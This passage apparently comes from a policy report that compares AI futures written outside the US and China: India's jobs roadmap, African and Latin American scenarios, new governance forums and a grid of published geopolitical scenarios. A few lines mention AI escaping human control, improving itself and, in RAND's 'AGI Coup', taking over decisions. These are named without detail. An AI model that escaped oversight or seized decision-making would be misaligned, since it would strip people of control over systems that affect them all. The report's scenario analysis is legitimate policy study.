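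Unlike AI 2027, these plans begin with a result the government wants and work back to the spending and laws it needs. A scenario would also have to cover what happens if chips arrive late, missiles hit the sites or AI makes much of the new economy's work unnecessary. Some Gulf officials have become more cautious. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress using AI over training new models, and the UAE's AI minister said his country would not build "blindly" ahead of demand.

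De Hoop Scheffer and colleagues compare Saudi Arabia with India as "pivotal powers", countries outside the traditional Western alliances that could affect how AI develops and who governs it. Saudi Arabia's advantages are money and energy, while India's are people and data. In 2024 Saudi Arabia created a $100 billion fund for digital technology, about 80 times the first budget allocation for India's national AI programme. India still ranked above Saudi Arabia, 10th to 14th, in the index of overall AI capacity they use. But it ranked only 40th in another index, of governments' readiness for AI, because its infrastructure and innovation lagged behind its talent.

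India had also done more than Saudi Arabia to influence international rules. As chair of the Global Partnership on AI, it won equal standing for countries outside the OECD. Saudi Arabia had a member on the UN's advisory body on AI but, in the report's judgement, had not yet meaningfully affected the negotiations.

The report predicted that Saudi Arabia could not stay neutral for long, because the United States is its main security partner and China its main trading partner. The UAE's 2025 agreement to cut AI ties with China fits that prediction, although it concerns a neighbour. India faces less of this pressure because its main strengths do not depend on American export licences. The Gulf states have to import much of their expertise as well as their chips. One workforce report found that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists had studied in the country, and foreign engineers can leave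 if the region comes under missile attack.

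## AI futures written in India, Africa and Latin America

Indian planners also regard people as the country's main strength, which is why much of their work on the future of AI concerns jobs. African and Latin American writers more often start with the world order and ask how much freedom to act it will leave their regions. All three regions have produced scenarios, but few of these consider AI that escapes human control.

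### India's two paths to 2031

*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) describes two possible paths for Indian companies that write software and answer customers' calls, many of them for foreign clients. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, produced it with the consultancy BCG and NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's association.

| Sector | Jobs in 2023 | 2031, if India carries on as usual | 2031, if India acts |
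|---|---|---|---|
| Technology services | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The paths NITI Aayog describes for India end 5.3 million jobs apart, and it attributes the whole difference to what the Indian government, companies and universities do. Its main proposal is a national "AI Talent Mission" to teach AI in schools, retrain workers and attract specialists. In its scenarios, the United States, China and the companies that build frontier models don't affect which path India takes.

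That makes sense only if AI remains a tool for workers. BCG observed more than 35 client projects and found that AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall, and by 50–60% for simple applications. The gain in running computer networks was under 10%. These figures probably became outdated quickly. At the rate METR estimated, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double about ten times between the roadmap's publication and the end of 2031.

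The advisers included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and the call-centre company Teleperformance. They know the work well, but their companies would benefit from publicly funded training, so they have a reason to present the problem as solvable. In his foreword to the roadmap, NITI Aayog's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, warns that India's technology sector could lose jobs by 2031. But at another launch he said AI would create jobs and add nearly $2 trillion to India's economy by 2035, according to People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them, and boost India's GDP*.

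A companion document, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), covers India's informal workers, such as street vendors and day labourers. It notes that most discussions of AI focus on white-collar professionals.

Indian planners also want public infrastructure for AI. The jobs roadmap calls for a shared collection of open-source tools and data and a national network of computing centres, partly to stop skilled people from leaving. The government already runs Bhashini, a translation service for Indian languages, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large language model in India. A model that explains a pension form in Odia doesn't need to match the most advanced American models, but it still needs chips, and India imports the best ones.

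In *The Global Politics of AI* (Founding Fuel, 2025), Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, takes seriously Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Some scientists propose limits on the computing power and speed of AI systems, but Waslekar thinks governments are too absorbed in the race to agree on them. He suggests that India, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Jordan, Turkey and Indonesia form a coalition to mediate between the great powers. The coalition would seek access to AI, control over national data and rules against existential threats. The article is a short essay rather than a scenario, so it does not explain why Washington or Beijing would listen.

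### Four African worlds in 2050

Africa's best-developed scenarios come from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a South African think tank. The ISS's *Global Power Shifts* builds them from two uncertainties: whether the world becomes more connected or more fragmented, and whether governments put sustainability and fairness ahead of quick growth. The researchers use International Futures, a forecasting model from the University of Denver, to estimate the results up to 2050.

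In Sustainable World, middle powers gradually rebuild international cooperation. In Growth World, the United States and China strike a grand bargain and trade flourishes, but inequality and emissions rise. In Divided World, which the ISS considers closest to the present, nationalism and rival blocs hold back growth. In World at War, US–China competition dominates everything and leads to a series of wars.

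The institute's *Africa in the World* estimates what this would mean for the continent. Africa's economy was worth $3.4 trillion in 2025. By 2050 it exceeds $17 trillion in Sustainable World but reaches only $10.8 trillion in Divided World and $9.6 trillion in World at War. In the best case, the number of Africans in extreme poverty falls from about 601 million to 207 million.

These gaps are a poor measure of how much US–China rivalry alone would harm Africa, because Sustainable World also assumes that African countries integrate their markets and improve schools, government and infrastructure. To separate the effects, the modellers would need to run one scenario with the same reforms in a hostile world order and another with a peaceful world order but no reforms.

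The United States and China remain the two leading powers in all four ISS scenarios, which therefore share part of the two-power framing. But the scenarios describe India as a potential "kingmaker" between the two if it improves its government and takes a more active part in world affairs. African countries together hold only about 5–8% of global power by 2050.

AI has almost no separate role in these projections. The model represents technology mainly through investment in information and communication equipment, so it cannot distinguish a country with many telephones from one with a superintelligent system. If AI transforms the economy in the 2030s, the figures for 2050 will be of little use in predicting what happens.

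Other African scenarios are more directly about AI. *The future of AI in Africa*, from the School of International Futures, presents four scenarios developed with four young researchers to encourage inclusive and responsible AI. The school's *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* reports that people involved in a programme on AI for development discussed possible futures in online workshops and in Dakar, Senegal. The school is British, but the process let Africans choose what the scenarios were about.

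Press Portal's *What will work look like in 2050 for today's children?* (2022), a set of South African scenarios, describes a future in which governments and companies watch everyone, people earn credits for good behaviour, and only an elite has salaried jobs. Some people escape to self-sufficient colonies or live in cooperatives that barter. Whether the future is this grim depends on how widely South Africa spreads control of technology and how far it reduces its emissions. South Africans can make these choices whatever happens between the US and China.

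### Parity in nuclear weapons and in AI

In *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026), a programme at the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) admitted that its World at War scenario did not adequately account for AI outside human control. The paper uses a forecast, almost certainly AI 2027, to argue that AI might begin improving itself in 2027. The ISS argues that Africa has a direct interest in preventing a disaster because its development depends on a stable international system.

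The argument for rivalry has three steps. First, no worldwide rules on AI can work unless both the United States and China accept them. Second, rivals are more likely to accept rules when they are roughly equal, as the history of nuclear weapons suggests. The United States used atomic bombs when it alone had them, but fear of retaliation prevented their use once the Soviet Union caught up, and the two countries later supported treaties and inspections. Third, the ISS puts China only seven months behind in AI, or 2.7% in model performance. The ISS regards this as parity and therefore as good news.

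AI 2027 provides some support for this. In its race ending, the American president refuses China's treaty, which would have been harder to do if the United States had not been ahead.

But the nuclear history does not quite show that parity comes first. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads than the United States during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Moscow could deter an attack with a smaller arsenal because it could do terrible damage in return. The closest equivalent in AI may be the ability to sabotage a rival's data centres, as in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and that doesn't require an equally good model.

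A country seven months behind in building nuclear warheads could still deter its rival, but the same lag might be decisive if AI were rapidly automating its own development. In AI 2027, the committee votes to continue development partly because DeepCent is so close behind. Parity can therefore make both sides more willing to negotiate and more afraid to pause. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether each side can check that the other has stopped. Model scores may overstate how equal the two countries are, since the United States hosts about seven times as much AI compute as China.

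The ISS also demands stronger public control over companies such as OpenAI and an end to openly available frontier models. It wants someone to have a "kill switch" in case a terrorist group adapts a powerful model. (Its main example of an open developer is OpenAI, whose leading models are in fact closed.) But open-weight models are the ones an African hospital or university can keep using if Washington cuts off access. The ISS weighs their general benefits against the danger, but a full account of African interests would also have to include the risk of relying on models that a foreign owner can switch off.

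Waslekar points out that five countries dominated the outcome of the negotiations over the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. An AI treaty on that model might protect Africans from catastrophe while letting a few governments decide which systems everyone else may run.

### Four world orders from Santiago

Latin America's broadest recent scenarios come from a commission convened by CEPAL, the UN's regional economic commission in Santiago, Chile. *Rupturas y oportunidades* ("Ruptures and opportunities", 2026) describes four possible world orders. The commission gives them no dates or probabilities and expects features of several to coexist.

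| World order | What the great powers do | Position of middle powers and Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| Stable multipolarity | Cooperate on shared problems while other economies grow | Gain influence through reformed institutions |
| Spheres of influence | Control their own regions, with the United States dominant in the Americas | Bargain over concessions under pressure |
| Extreme decoupling | The United States and China build two incompatible economic and technological systems | Face pressure to join one side |
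| Middle-power revival | Compete, but no longer set the agenda alone | Mediate and help to write the rules |

In the second of these worlds, CEPAL's commission mentions AI as a strategic sector, alongside the energy transition. In the third, digital trade and new technologies develop without common rules. None of the four worlds depends on when AGI arrives or who builds it. The commission advises Latin American governments to avoid rigid alignment with any power and to seek workable agreements rather than unanimity.

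Adding Carnegie's frontier premium could make these scenarios more useful for thinking about AI. In a world of spheres of influence, a large premium would let Washington use access to advanced AI to influence Brazil's trade with China. If the premium were small, Washington would have to persuade Brazil to ban Chinese open-weight models, which would be harder than telling an American company to stop serving Brazil.

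Chile's national science council commissioned *Bases para la actualización del Reporte de Futuros* ("Foundations for updating the Futures Report"; Ferrada Jiménez, Parraguez Camus and colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven international foresight reports covering roughly 2025 to 2050. The study found that the reports broadly agreed that technology had become a source of geopolitical power and that institutions were adapting too slowly. It also describes a dilemma for countries without a leading technology industry, which risk dependence if they join international networks and isolation if they build everything at home.

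Ferrada Jiménez and colleagues also found that international reports tend to underestimate institutional weakness and inequality in emerging economies. Some reports assume that governments can absorb any technological shock. This may partly reflect who writes them. Of the ten sources the researchers name in their main comparison, only *Brasil 2050* is Latin American. They list it under climate and under health and food, but credit the finding about technology and power to Roland Berger, Sitra and the OECD, all based in Europe.

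CEPAL's economic research concentrates on who benefits from AI. Jung and Katz's *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* ("The economic impact of AI in Latin America") examines a region that lags in investment and skills. Use of AI is less of a problem. RedCLARA's *Latin America and the Caribbean accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence* reports a CEPAL estimate that the region accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI services but only 11% of its internet users. The figures do not show whether people use AI for work, but they suggest that access to a chatbot is no longer the main obstacle.

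| Work | Horizon | Assumed AI | Main uncertainty | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog, jobs roadmap | 2031 | Tools and agents that raise productivity | Whether India trains its workers in time | No role in choosing the path |
| Waslekar's essay | No date | AI that may escape control | Whether countries can agree on limits | Rivals that need a mediator |
| Institute for Security Studies, four worlds | 2050 | No separate assumption | Openness and sustainability | Leading powers throughout |
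| Institute for Security Studies, essay on rivalry | From 2027 | AI that improves itself | Whether rules come before a crisis | Near-equals who must both agree |
| South African scenarios of work | 2050 | AI that helps organise and monitor work | Control of technology; climate policy | Not part of the main uncertainty |
| CEPAL | No date | One strategic sector among several | Type of world order | Cooperate, divide the world or separate |
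| Ferrada Jiménez and colleagues | 2025–2050 | A source of national power | Cooperation or rival blocs | Part of a wider technological contest |

### Reasons for each agenda

The ISS essay and Waslekar discuss loss of control, while the NITI Aayog, CEPAL and Chilean works concentrate on jobs, dependence and governments' ability to cope. A labour ministry has to plan for the workers it is responsible for, and it can change a training programme far more easily than a decision inside an American laboratory. The second group's focus therefore doesn't imply a belief that catastrophe is impossible.

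African writers have a further reason to focus on employment. *Predicting a brighter future for Africa* (Cilliers and Signé, 2025), co-written by the head of the ISS programme, argues that labour is still Africa's largest asset and main source of growth, despite AI. If that is right, education and jobs matter more to Africa's future than when AGI arrives. But the claim depends on how capable AI becomes. AI that could do most office work would reduce the value of workers who hoped to sell their services abroad, though nurses and builders might keep their advantage for longer.

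Emrys Schoemaker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva gives another reason to be careful about starting from AGI. Governments that accept a forecast of permanent American and Chinese dominance may conclude that all they can do is choose a patron. If they think cheap open models could keep up, they have a reason to build something together. He therefore sees the forecast itself as political. However, a government that assumes open models will keep up could be badly unprepared if they don't.

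The argument for addressing loss of control is that a state with no data centres would be no safer from an uncontrolled superintelligence than the state that built it. Poorer countries might have little influence over the outcome, but they have votes at the UN and could support limits that larger powers find hard to propose to each other.

Governments can pursue both agendas, as Waslekar proposes, but the two agendas conflict over open-weight models. Schoemaker wants countries to combine their purchasing power to create demand for open, multilingual models, while the ISS wants to stop the release of open frontier models. A possible compromise would restrict the most dangerous models and leave older or less capable ones open, though governments would have to keep deciding which models to restrict as AI improved.

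### How a new model reaches an Indian call centre

Outsourced office work links countries that build no frontier models to those that do. For example, an American online retailer might pay an Indian company $15 million a year for 1,000 people to answer calls about orders, returns and refunds. A developer in California could then release a model that can handle most of these calls.

When the contract comes up for renewal, the retailer asks for a lower price. The Indian company keeps 300 people for difficult cases and uses the model for everything else. The new contract is worth $7 million, of which $2 million goes to the developer in California. The amount that stays in India falls from $15 million to $5 million, even though each remaining worker handles more customers. The retailer could also buy the model directly and end the contract.

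The company then stops recruiting graduates, shops near its office lose customers and the government collects less tax. No Indian official has made a decision, and the developer may not have considered India when it chose the release date.

A simple formula extends the case to the whole technology services sector. If the sector starts with 8 million workers, output per worker rises by a fraction *g*, and clients buy a fraction *d* more work, then:

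Jobs = 8 million × (1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*)

| Rise in output per worker | Jobs if clients buy no more work | Extra work needed to reach 10 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7 million | 50% |
| 50% | 5.3 million | 88% |
| 100% | 4 million | 150% |

If demand did not grow, a productivity gain of only a third would reduce the sector to the 6 million jobs in NITI Aayog's worse path. BCG had already seen larger gains on simple applications. The better path therefore requires clients to buy much more software. They might, because lower prices would let hospitals and small businesses order programs they cannot afford now. NITI Aayog also expects new kinds of work, and notes that Indian workers once went on strike against computers that later created an industry. But that industry grew because people had to do the new work. If AI agents can write the extra software too, demand could rise without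 bringing the jobs back.

Losing access to frontier AI could hurt the same companies. If an order like the one in June 2026 cut off only foreigners, an Indian contractor might lose the model it had promised to use, while an American competitor kept it.

Under the coding rule for scenarios, India counts as reacting in this story. It could still limit the harm by retraining workers before contracts expire, finding customers at home, or moving into work that has to be done in person. All of these depend on early warning. A country that hopes to attract its first call centres may instead never get those jobs, and the loss will not show up in its unemployment figures.

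### From New Delhi to Geneva and Shanghai

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the summit as a shift in focus from theoretical dangers to spreading AI's benefits, and as an attempt by India to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China.

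The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) states that AI fulfils its promise only "when its benefits are shared by humanity". Its seven themes include skills, wider access, trustworthy systems and energy efficiency. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration by the end of the summit and also took note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsements.

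The summit also produced commitments on frontier AI. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that these cover data on how people use AI and what this means for jobs and skills. Such data could give India the early warning it needs, provided it is recent and detailed enough. For example, if an AI company saw foreign retailers moving customer service to its model, Indian officials could learn of it before the contracts expired.

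The next forum, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took place in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and was open to every UN member. A new scientific panel supports the process. Its preliminary report, *Informe preliminar del Panel Científico Internacional Independiente sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (United Nations, 2026), appeared in Spanish that month, which removes one translation barrier for Latin American officials. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, is sceptical of the UN's efforts because they cannot produce binding rules and nobody there is discussing a treaty.

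Schoemaker sees more value in the UN because a state can take part without choosing a bloc. The secretary-general, António Guterres, has pointed to a new network to help countries build AI skills and to forthcoming recommendations on a global fund. The network and fund would matter to a country short of chips and engineers, but their value depends on money governments have yet to provide.

Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including ten from Africa, signed its founding agreement on 16 July. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping describes it as a response to the call of the Global South. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister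 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Togo and Iran.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* counted 37 WAICO members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia joined. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico did not, so WAICO lacks several of the Global South's most influential countries.

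The agreement gives WAICO modest powers and, according to Magliveras, covers only civilian AI. WAICO can match countries that need AI services with suppliers, train people, encourage open-source projects and help members align their rules and standards. Its listed functions don't include inspecting frontier developers or stopping training runs. Members will pay according to their economic capacity, and companies may contribute money if the governing council approves.

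Each decision requires consensus or, if that fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members in attendance. If all 37 ratify the agreement and vote, a proposal needs 25 votes. The 13 African members could therefore block any proposal by voting together, including a standard China wanted. But the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so a few countries could set the first rules before most African governments have a vote.

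China's influence will also depend on what it offers outside the council. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is about 1,000 a year, far fewer than the millions of workers NITI Aayog wants to retrain. Cheap models and cloud services could matter much more, because if members build their public systems on Chinese technology, Chinese standards may spread without a vote. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will bring real pluralism or lead members to adopt those standards.

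Schoemaker says that membership of Pax Silica, Washington's own initiative, depends on political alignment. On 14 July, two days before the signing in Shanghai, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, anchored in the United States, to check frontier models before release. African governments would have no obvious say in that body, even if they bought the models.

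Schoemaker's alternative is for countries to bargain together. The Smart Africa alliance set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 to pool resources, after African leaders had announced a $60 billion AI fund in Kigali. So far the alliance has received much less than it has been promised. A group that negotiated for a whole continent's schools and ministries could still ask an AI company for lower prices, support for African languages and notice before any loss of service. As with European regulation, the company would be most likely to agree while it had spare computing power.

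## Geopolitical futures that are rarely written

Listing the main choices open to a scenario writer, combining them, and checking which combinations existing work covers would show which futures the published scenarios leave out. This is more systematic than naming missing futures one by one, which depends on the reader's interests. Two American organisations, RAND and the Council on Foreign Relations, have come closest to a systematic search of this kind.

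### Eight futures from RAND

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They sort its possible futures by whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and by who gains power as a result.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
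|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The RAND researchers chose these futures for their impact, not their probability, and do not claim the set is complete. They tested early drafts in 26 anonymous interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, but do not say which countries the interviewees came from. They warn that any blind spots among these experts may have carried over into the scenarios.

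The columns measure gains and losses only for the United States and its adversaries. In the first future, companies and laboratories in Europe and Japan also develop AGI, but it still counts as a future that empowers the United States. One early draft described a world in which a single country or alliance controlled AGI and left others "out in the AGI cold". The final set describes that world from the leader's side. Pavel and colleagues also mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense. It might be the most important of the five for a reader in Nairobi or São Paulo, but they give it no column because such gains often favour one side.

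Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also describe eight worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, they ask whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or focusing on wider use. None of these questions is about what a third country does.

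### 362 answers about 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed experts instead of writing long scenarios. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Few of them can reflect Washington's order that Anthropic cut off foreign users, which came four days before the survey closed.

Respondents used one slider to show how widely the ability to build frontier AI would have spread by 2035, from two or three actors to dozens. They used another to show how far countries would follow common rules. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, combines the two scales into four worlds:

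| | Few frontier developers | Many frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Competing rules | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |
| Common rules | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

More than 80% of respondents expected competing rules. They split on the spread of capabilities, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% diffusion. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so few expected a middle course in which, say, ten actors could build frontier models. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64, so the small majority for diffusion was due to the oldest group.

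CFR invited its own members and people from a network of foreign policy institutes to take its survey. Of the 232 respondents who described themselves, 84% were based in North America. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and South-East Asia each had under 1%, or at most two people. The survey asked how poorer countries might benefit from AI, and 64% of those who answered thought this would require a shift to models that need far less data, energy and compute. That may well be right, but it is mostly the opinion of people in North America.

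The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a general survey about the next ten years, shows that a wider sample is possible. It had 447 respondents from 72 countries, although about half were American citizens. Other governments also hold exercises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a workshop that the Canadian research centre ran in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister.

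### Eighty-one combinations

Neither the RAND table nor the CFR survey treats access to AI or control of the chip supply as a main variable, though these two factors have mattered a great deal to countries other than the United States and China. Adding them gives four questions with three possible answers each, or 81 combinations.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How many states are at the frontier? | One, two, or three or more |
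| What access do other states have to frontier models? | Open, licensed or denied |
| Who makes the main decisions about frontier AI? | Companies, states or an international body |
| Who controls what is needed to make AI chips? | One bloc, two rival blocs (split), or many suppliers (dispersed) |

A state is at the frontier if developers under its authority can train, or greatly improve, one of the most capable models. A laboratory owned by several states counts for each of them. Supplies are dispersed if any country with enough money can find a seller.

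Nine combinations contradict these definitions. If an international body is in charge, its members have some access to the AI it controls, so one state cannot be alone at the frontier while all others are denied access. That removes three combinations, one for each kind of supply. If anyone can download the best models and buy the chips to improve them, more than two states can reach the frontier. That removes another six and leaves 72.

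The next table places 16 published scenarios in the grid, including the four worlds of Winter-Levy and his Carnegie co-authors and four of CFG's futures. A scenario that does not discuss supplies is placed as if the United States and its allies still control most of them. The table leaves out RAND's AGI Coup, in which AI makes the decisions; RAND's two futures in which development halts; and CFG's Takeoff, in which AI automates its own development.

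| Scenario | States at the frontier | Access for others | Main decider | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, at the October vote; CFG's Arms race | Two | Denied | States | One bloc |
| *Europe 2031* | Two | Licensed | States | One bloc |
| Cold War 2 | Two | Licensed | States | Split |
| Transform or Die; Adopt for Advantage | Two | Open | Companies | One bloc |
| CFG's Diplomacy, with a treaty | Two | Licensed | International body | One bloc |
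| The New '90s; Tiered Access | One | Licensed | States | One bloc |
| Chokepoint World | One | Denied | States | One bloc |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | Licensed | States | Split |
| CFG's Big AI, without a European rival | One | Licensed | Companies | One bloc |
| Coalition of Democracies | Three or more | Licensed | States | One bloc |
| Plan A | Three or more | Licensed | International body | One bloc |
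| CFG's Plateau | Three or more | Open | Companies | One bloc |
| The Wild Frontier | Three or more | Open | Companies | Dispersed |

The scenarios fill 13 cells and leave 59 empty. Counting the filled cells by decider and supplies shows where the gaps are largest:

| Main decider | One bloc | Split | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 7 |
| States | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
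| International body | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 |

One bloc controls the supply of chips in ten of the 13 filled cells. None of the 13 includes an international body that denies AI to outsiders or a government that lets the whole world download the best models.

An empty cell can describe an unlikely future. One combines three or more states at the frontier, dispersed supplies and an international body that denies AI to everyone else. The definitions allow this, but it is hard to see why a country able to buy its own chips would obey the body. The count of 59 empty cells is also not a probability, because some cells cover many more plausible worlds than others. Some placements are debatable. The committee in AI 2027 includes company executives, so another reader might classify that scenario as one with companies in charge. The grid includes only 16 scenarios, so someone may already have written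 one that belongs in an empty cell.

The grid is still useful for choosing which scenarios to write next. Some of the empty cells could be reached by a believable chain of events, and a few of the filled cells contain only one version of a future that could go quite differently.

### China in the lead

RAND's Authoritarian Advantage is the only scenario in the table with China alone at the frontier. In it, China wins mainly because AGI suits authoritarian government. Surveillance software identifies dissidents, robots replace low-skilled workers, and the ruler gets advice from AGI without the flattery he used to get from officials. Unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. China offers surveillance technology and shared compute to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.

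In another scenario, China would build better AI first. CNAS advises Washington to prepare for this. It could happen if the Tengchong scientists are right that AGI needs a body, because China's factories would then give AI experience that American data centres can't. This scenario would reverse many of the roles in AI 2027. American spies would try to steal the Chinese model, Washington would offer a treaty, and Japan and Germany would have to decide whether to rent their AI from Beijing.

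The main reason to doubt this story is the American lead in compute. American companies already control about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, and an article in *Foreign Affairs* reports that the largest American ones plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy. China would struggle to overcome that lead with present methods, so the scenario requires either a new method or something that stops the Americans.

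### A deal that shuts out everyone else

In RAND's missing fifth outcome, which corresponds to an empty part of the grid, the United States and China control frontier AI together and deny it to all other states. CFR's respondents thought an agreement between the two was the most likely source of binding international rules. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal note that such an agreement would leave most of the world "on the sidelines". Plan A and Yan Xuetong's forecast for 2035 also begin with a bilateral deal, but the two governments then bring in other countries.

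The two rivals might find it easiest to agree that nobody else should have the technology. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and the spread of AI to more actors, could lead rivals to cooperate on non-proliferation. Washington and Beijing could begin by banning open-weight models above a certain ability, perhaps after a terrorist attack. They could then require a licence for every large data centre. Since most of the world's AI compute is in the two countries, they would have fairly little to police abroad.

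Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks an AI arms control deal is very unlikely for now. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026), he estimates that American labs are six to twelve months ahead, but writes that China still believes it can overtake them. He finds no case in which two unequal powers agreed to limit a critical technology when the limits would have removed the leader's advantage, or held back the weaker side before it had accepted defeat.

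That history is stronger evidence against limits on the two powers themselves than against a pact to exclude others. The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. But China would lose something under an AI version, because its companies attract foreign users with open-weight models. Beijing would agree only if it feared the spread of those models more than it valued those users.

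### Several powers with open models

Two scenarios in the table combine open models with three or more states at the frontier. In CFG's Plateau, Europe nearly catches up because progress slows. In RAND's Wild Frontier, chips and models spread to states, companies and militants, and governments can no longer cope. Neither describes a more orderly world in which AI keeps improving and five or six states stay close to the leaders.

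Such a world could begin when a Chinese company publishes a model near the frontier. India, France, Brazil and South Korea download it, train it further and share their improvements. If the original training run cost $500 million and each country spent a tenth of that, each would get the original model and $200 million worth of further work for $50 million. More than 65% of CFR's respondents thought that a major open release would spread frontier capabilities, and a similar share thought the same would happen if a group of Global South states trained its own models.

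The four countries would be equals but would still depend on the Chinese company to keep publishing its models. If it stopped, they would have to pay for the next large training run themselves or fall behind. Criminals would also have access to open models, and after one serious attack the group might split over whether to keep publishing them.

### A laboratory with many owners

Several states could set up a laboratory together to pay for that training run. Some of RAND's interviewees favoured a "CERN for AI", which would bring AGI development into a single multilateral body. Others doubted it could work and preferred that the United States stay ahead with a few trusted partners. None of RAND's eight futures includes such a laboratory. In AI 2027, diplomats discuss one but cannot agree.

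Proposals for a shared AI laboratory differ on whether it would have competitors. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, so the consortium would need the consent of both the United States and China. The shared laboratory that CFG recommended for Europe would be one developer among several. It could operate without a worldwide ban but would still need chips that the United States could withhold.

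A serious accident might make the stronger version possible, if each power preferred a share in a joint project to the risk that a rival would build something dangerous alone. More than 70% of CFR's respondents expected an accident to make international rules more coherent. The members would then have to agree on how to divide the votes. The United States would have a majority if votes followed compute, but countries with hardly any chips could overrule it if every state had one vote, as at CERN. Physicists can accept that system because nobody expects CERN's results to decide a war.

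The laboratory might also be too slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, belongs to the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on ten years later, but a 2024 revision put the start of research in 2034. Such delays would be acceptable for an AI laboratory only if an enforced monopoly protected it from competitors.

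### When new chips stop arriving

The physical supply of chips could also fail. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, AI causes the crisis because China fears falling behind for good and may threaten to take Taiwan by force. But the cause might be unrelated to AI, such as a war between the two Koreas that closes the factories making much of the world's fast memory, or an earthquake that stops production in Taiwan. The grid can show such an event only as a move from one cell to another, for example when control of supplies passes from one bloc to two.

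Figures from earlier comparisons give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. At the growth rate that Dean forecast for AI 2027, new chips would add about 130 units in a year. Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, so it would add about five of those units. If all the chip factories outside China closed for two years and Huawei's kept working, China would reach about 20 units while the United States stayed at 72, and the American advantage would fall from about seven to one to about three and a half to one. Huawei might also lose foreign parts, which would slow China's growth.

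Chips already in use would become much more valuable. American companies would have to choose between training new models and serving customers, and might cut off foreign customers first. Over half of CFR's respondents expected a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate AI capabilities. But a crisis like this might also strengthen countries that host data centres, such as the UAE and Malaysia.

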